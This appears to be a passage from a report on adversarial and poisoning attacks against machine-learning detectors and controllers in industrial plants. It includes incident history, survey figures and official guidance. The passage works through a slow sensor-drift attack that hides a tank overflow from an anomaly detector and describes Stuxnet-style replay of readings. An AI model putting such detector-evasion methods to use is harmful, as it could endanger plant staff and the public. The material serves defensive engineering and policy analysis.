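The level gauge sends its reading over the plant network to both the PLC and the detector, so the testers let the attacker replace it with any value from 0 to 1,000 mm. The flow meters have separate wiring, so the testers assume the attacker can't change their readings. A float switch closes the inlet when the level reaches 950 mm. Staff need 20 minutes to close the inlet by hand, and the level rises 40 mm in that time, so an alarm has to sound before the real level reaches 910 mm for them to close it before the switch does.

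The plant sets four pass marks in advance:

| Test | Pass mark | First result | Result after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in eight weeks without authority | At most 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Missed cases among 100 simulated faults and unconcealed attacks | At most 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest real level without an alarm, in 100 adaptive attacks | Below 910 mm | 910 mm reached every time | 870 mm |
| Ten fallback drills | Inlet closed within 20 minutes each time | Passed | Passed |

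The first two pass marks are strict enough that a poor detector is unlikely to meet them by luck. A detector that averaged one false alarm a week would have only a 4% chance of raising three or fewer in eight weeks. One that missed 10% of cases would have a 2% chance of missing four or fewer in 100. The second calculation applies only to faults and attacks like the simulated ones.

The detector fails the third test. The attacker uses the slow drift described earlier, under-reporting the rise by 0.5 mm a minute, so the real level is 900 mm when the pump first starts. The attacker then reports the drop correctly, so the next filling starts at a real level of 600 mm and a reported level of 500 mm. The real level passes 910 mm when the gauge shows about 733 mm, and the alarm has not sounded.

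The engineers add a second check. At the start of every eight-hour shift, an operator reads the level from a sight glass on the tank. The detector adds the measured flows to that reading and sounds an alarm if the gauge differs from the result by more than 40 mm. The operator may misread the glass by 10 mm, and errors of 1% in the flow meters add about 20 mm over a shift. In the worst case, the gauge is therefore wrong by 70 mm, and the pump starts at 870 mm instead of 800 mm. The attacker can still stay hidden but can no longer make the tank overflow. Because the detector has changed, the engineers repeat all four tests, with eight weeks of new data for the first.

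The fallback begins when the alarm sounds or the detector receives no data for five minutes. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) note in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* that detectors of this kind do not identify the manipulated sensor. Staff therefore stop relying on the gauge at once, read the sight glass and operate the inlet valve by hand until someone has checked every instrument. In the drills, the testers also switch off the detector's computer and lift the float by hand to confirm that the inlet closes without the computer.

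The plant retrains its model every month, so an eight-week trial would not finish before the next version is due. The engineers could retrain once a quarter instead and keep the old version in use while the new one runs without affecting the plant. They would repeat the simulated attacks for every new version, and also train a trial copy on data in which 1% of the records are mislabelled attacks to test its tolerance for contamination.

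## Working plants: incidents, surveys and official guidance

Researchers carried out all the model attacks described so far, using simulations, recordings or their own equipment. Official advisories and industry surveys from 2025 and 2026 describe intruders who reprogrammed controllers, falsified operators' screens and stole plant data. These sources document no case of an adversarial input or poisoned training data misleading a working plant's model.

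In a press release by Nozomi Networks (2026), a vendor of industrial security products, BlastWave's chief executive Tom Sego claims that attackers already use AI to poison the models meant to automate plant networks. He gives no example, and BlastWave sells protection against these attackers.

### Why an attack might not be on record

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no attack has occurred. Cyberattacks with physical consequences are rare. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites a count of 57 worldwide in 2025 by the security vendor Waterfall. If the victims matched the respondents to an industry survey discussed below, 37% of them used or were piloting AI in their operations, and in 26% of those cases the AI could send commands to the control system. Only about five of the 57 attacks would then have hit such a system, and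 the intruders would still have had to choose the model as their target.

Intruders usually have an easier option than fooling a model, since anyone who can reprogram a PLC can open a valve directly. Fooling a model is worth the effort mainly if a detector would otherwise raise the alarm, or if a learned controller is the only part of the plant the intruder can reach.

A successful attack could also look like an accident. If an intruder hides an overflow by falsifying the tank's level reading, and the data historian stores the false reading, investigators may blame a faulty gauge. To recognise the attack, they would need an independent measurement and a record of what the model received. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine government agencies recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every AI component, but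 a plant that hasn't kept these logs can't reconstruct them afterwards.

Plants already struggle to detect ordinary intrusions quickly. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so sure* (2026) describes a survey of 696 practitioners by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Of those surveyed, 34% had an incident in their industrial systems in the previous 12 months. Staff detected 41% of the incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in 2024 and 2025.

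### Falsified readings in real plants

Since at least 2010, when security researchers discovered Stuxnet, attackers have had the kind of access needed for a concealment attack. The malware reprogrammed Siemens controllers and damaged centrifuges at the uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, Iran. According to a 2013 analysis by Ralph Langner, a specialist in control-system security, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges. Both the operators' screens and the controller's own program, which was meant to protect the centrifuges, received the recorded readings.

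Stuxnet did not target a trained model, but an anomaly detector that took its data from the infected controllers would also have received the recorded readings. In Erba and colleagues' experiments, replaying every reading from an earlier day cut a detector's recall to 0.07. Stuxnet's 21-second loop might have been easier to catch than a whole day's data, because the noise in real sensors does not repeat exactly and a simple program can search for identical stretches.

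Attackers falsified operators' displays again in 2026. Mondaq's *Federal Agencies Warn Of Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploiting Internet-Facing Operational Technology Devices* reports that six US agencies warned on 7 April that hackers linked to Iran were attacking PLCs exposed to the internet, including those at water, energy and government facilities. The hackers altered the PLCs' settings files and put false data on displays, and several organisations suffered disruptions and financial losses. The first warning concerned Rockwell Automation equipment, according to Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems*. The agencies' July update also names Schneider Electric and Siemens, according to *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs* (Edwards, 2026).

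The Eurasia Review opinion piece *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* points out that the agencies did not document a catastrophic physical failure. They also did not report an attack on a machine-learning model. If the hackers changed only what the screens showed, an anomaly detector at one of these sites would still have had the true readings and could have warned the operators.

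Some attackers are also collecting the process knowledge that Zizzo and colleagues found crucial to avoiding detection. TechTarget reports that researchers at the security company Dragos observed several groups mapping control loops and stealing configuration files and alarm data. Such data could help an intruder estimate how far a reading can depart from normal before anyone reacts. Dragos sells industrial security and benefits from alarming findings. The information these groups collected would also help with attacks that don't involve machine learning.

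### AI systems that can send commands

SANS carried out a second survey in 2026, on AI in industrial plants. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one*, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the systems already in operation, 26% could send data or commands to the control system, usually through the cloud. Another 26% of respondents did not know whether theirs could.

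If all of the 37% were operational deployments, about 10 in 100 organisations would have AI that can write to a control system, and up to 10 more might have it without knowing. The true numbers are lower because some of the 37% were pilots. Some of these systems may write only data, such as a forecast for an operator's screen, and never change a setpoint.

The uncertainty arises because such a system typically combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment. Michael Hoffman found in his SANS report that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. Without this information, engineers can't plan a meaningful robustness test, because they can't tell whether a wrong output would reach the process. Hoffman recommends checking the AI's setpoints in the same way as an operator's, using the fixed limits described earlier for learned controllers,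 and requiring a person to approve changes that affect safety.

The survey has several weaknesses. According to its announcement, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), SANS thanked a sponsor and presented the results with a marketing director of OPSWAT, a security vendor. Neither the announcement nor the Help Net Security article gives the number of respondents. People who answer a SANS survey are also probably more interested in security than the average plant manager.

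Some answers are also hard to take literally. In this survey, 58% of respondents said they had seen adaptive malware designed to evade industrial detection tools in the past year, but only 34% in the other SANS survey reported any incident. The samples differ, and some respondents may have counted malware that their defences blocked. This survey mostly covers attacks that use AI, such as automated scanning and cloned voices, so the results don't show how often anyone attacks a plant's models.

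Cisco, which sells industrial network equipment, got a much higher figure for AI use. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* (2026) reports that 61% of the more than 1,000 decision-makers Cisco surveyed in 19 countries were deploying AI at scale, and only 14% were still exploring or piloting it. The survey covered transport companies as well as factories and utilities, and it included uses such as quality inspection. The 61% therefore doesn't contradict SANS's 37%, and it can't be used to estimate how many plants let a model influence control.

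### Few tested protections

A survey published by Nozomi Networks in July 2026 covered attacks on models more directly. The analyst firm Takepoint Research conducted it, and Nozomi Networks, BlastWave and the trade publication Industrial Cyber sponsored it. Just over a third of respondents had controls to protect AI tools and models against manipulation, adversarial inputs or compromised suppliers, but only 7.6% were very confident in these controls because they had tested them. And 11.9% had a formal, reviewed map of the AI decisions that could directly affect a physical process, a safety system or continued operation.

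The press release gives no sample size, but all its one-decimal percentages are consistent with 302 respondents, and with some larger samples. A sample of 302 would mean that 23 people had tested controls in which they were very confident, and 36 had mapped the decisions. Even if Takepoint had picked those 302 people at random, the margins of error for the two percentages would be about 3 and 4 percentage points.

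Takepoint Research's *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026) used a non-random sample. Its anonymous online form takes four to five minutes and offers participants early access to the results. Giving a company name is optional, so several people from one company could have answered undetected. Both sponsoring vendors sell products that become more attractive if plants seem unprotected, although Takepoint promises "No vendor agenda".

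The first six of the twelve questions concern AI for cybersecurity, such as threat detection. The later questions behind the 7.6% and the 11.9% cover all AI in the industrial environment, but some people may still have answered with their security tools in mind. The percentages also appear to include respondents whose plants had no AI to protect. Among those who had controls, roughly one in five were very confident because of tests.

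The Takepoint and SANS figures cannot be combined because the two surveys covered different respondents and different systems. Both suggest that many organisations do not know which of their AI systems could affect the process. Plant staff can find out without buying anything, by tracing where each model's output goes and who or what acts on it.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most detailed official advice on AI in industrial plants is the guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published on 3 December 2025. The agencies ask plants to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. NSA (2025), one of the partners, summarises this as using AI only where its benefits clearly outweigh the risks. The guidance covers machine-learning models as well as large language models and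 software agents built on them.

The agencies advise plants to know where they store training data and to control who can view or change it, including vendors with remote or cloud access. They list deliberate and accidental poisoning as risks. They also want plants to send data out to an AI system instead of giving it a permanent connection into the plant network. An intruder who takes over the AI system then has no ready route to the controllers.

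The agencies recommend testing a model on dedicated equipment first, then on more realistic systems, including real controllers connected to a simulation, before trying it in production. They also recommend regular attack exercises and threat models that include adversarial inputs and poisoning. They do not specify a perturbation budget, attack method or pass mark, so a plant could follow the guidance by testing against either a single-gradient-step attack or an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the model.

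In the agencies' example, a fictional company wants a model that predicts generator failures 30 days in advance. It plans to encrypt or otherwise protect its data, log every access and keep false alarms rare, but none of its requirements involves testing the model on falsified readings. It will judge the project by whether downtime falls by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk in the example is that the company replaces equipment too early, although an attacker would more likely want the model to miss a failure.

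Much of the guidance concerns human oversight. The agencies want people to take part in critical decisions and advise against letting AI control equipment without a person involved. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it. Operators should learn to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. This protects better than asking someone to approve the output on a screen, which an intruder may also have falsified.

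The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments, because it can generate plausible but false information. A language model that explains an alarm to an operator does not make the decision, but it could still influence it. If the model wrongly attributes rising pressure to a faulty sensor, the operator may wait too long to act. The advice about checking other evidence applies here too.

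Finally, the agencies ask plants to have ways to bypass an AI system and return to conventional automation or manual operation. They advise plants to define in advance how poorly the system must perform before they switch, and to include AI failures in their safety procedures and plans for responding to attacks.

Manual operation may be less dependable than managers expect. In the SANS survey that included the 696 practitioners, all the security leaders who answered expected their plants to keep running through a full compromise of their business computers, and 62% planned to rely temporarily on manual controls. Among the practitioners, only 15% thought their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know, as Help Net Security reports. SANS asked about losing all central control, which is much worse than switching off one model. A plant whose PLCs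 still work can often return to fixed setpoints, so the 15% probably understates how many could operate without AI. The results are still a good reason to run a drill before relying on manual operation.

### Newer guidance on access to the plant

On 8 October 2026 the NSA published guidance on "zero trust" in industrial systems. Zero trust means assuming an intruder may already be inside the network and continually verifying users, devices and communications. According to MeriTalk, the guidance is mainly for US defence and national security systems, but the NSA also recommends it to people who protect other critical infrastructure. The agency set no deadline in its announcement and acknowledged that old equipment may not support the necessary controls.

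The guidance concerns access to the plant in general, not the robustness of models. It could still prevent some of the attacks in the water-treatment experiments, where an intruder altered the data on its way to the detector. If the detector accepts only data verified as coming unchanged from the PLC, that intruder has to take over the PLC or the sensor instead. Verification does not stop an attacker who has already done so, because the false readings carry a valid signature.

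NIST is also revising its 2023 guide to industrial security. It released a draft on 21 September 2026 and is taking comments until 30 November, according to Eurasia Review.

### What supports the advice

The nine agencies cite no experiments in the December 2025 guidance. Its three references cover network layers, functional safety and the settings of language models. Six companies contributed to the guidance, including the security vendors Nozomi Networks, Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks. Research does support some of the recommendations, but others rest on engineering judgement or on incidents.

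| Recommendation | Made by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Control and check training data | CISA and partners | Experiments in which mislabelled records and slow poisoning weakened detectors |
| Protect data on its way to the model | CISA and partners | Experiments in which falsifying only the detector's data hid most attacks |
| Attack the model in tests | CISA and partners | Experiments in which defences passed weak attacks and failed strong ones |
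| Limit setpoints and their rate of change | Hoffman, for SANS | Engineering judgement and simple calculation |
| Involve a person in critical decisions | CISA and partners | Engineering judgement |
| Prepare to run without the AI | CISA and partners | Engineering judgement |
| Keep language models out of safety decisions | CISA and partners | Judgement, based on their tendency to invent facts |
| Take PLCs off the public internet | Six US agencies | Incidents at working sites |

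The experiments show that models have weaknesses, but not that plants following the advice suffer fewer successful attacks. Showing that would require comparing similar plants over many years, and the comparison would have no data because no attacks on models have been documented.

The advice on human oversight has the least direct support from the experiments described so far, because recorded data can't include an operator's reaction. Researchers could test it in a training simulator by giving operators falsified readings and measuring how long they take to notice, with and without an independent gauge. Fixed setpoint limits need less evidence of this kind, because engineers can calculate how far the setpoint can move and check the result on the equipment.

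### What European law requires

None of this guidance is legally binding. CISA and its partners state that theirs is voluntary and creates no new obligations. But the European Union imposes legal duties, mostly on companies that develop or sell AI systems and machines.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning and adversarial inputs. Backup and fail-safe plans can count towards robustness. The Act sets no perturbation budget or minimum accuracy under attack, so the details depend on technical standards and on what the developer can justify. Companies that use high-risk systems have duties too, including human oversight and monitoring.

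The Act's high-risk category includes AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and in certain regulated products. Many models in plants fall outside it. A model that helps control the pressure in a gas network could qualify. A detector that a waterworks uses only to spot hackers probably does not, because the Act's introductory text excludes components whose sole purpose is cybersecurity. A camera that checks printed logos is also unlikely to qualify.

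According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 15 is therefore not yet binding on either group, though a system that a plant orders now may still be in use when it becomes binding.

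The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from 20 January 2027, whether or not a machine contains AI. Where the risks call for it, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must also have an outside body assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. How the two laws divide responsibility for AI built into machines depends on their amended texts, so manufacturers should not rely on summaries from before July 2026.
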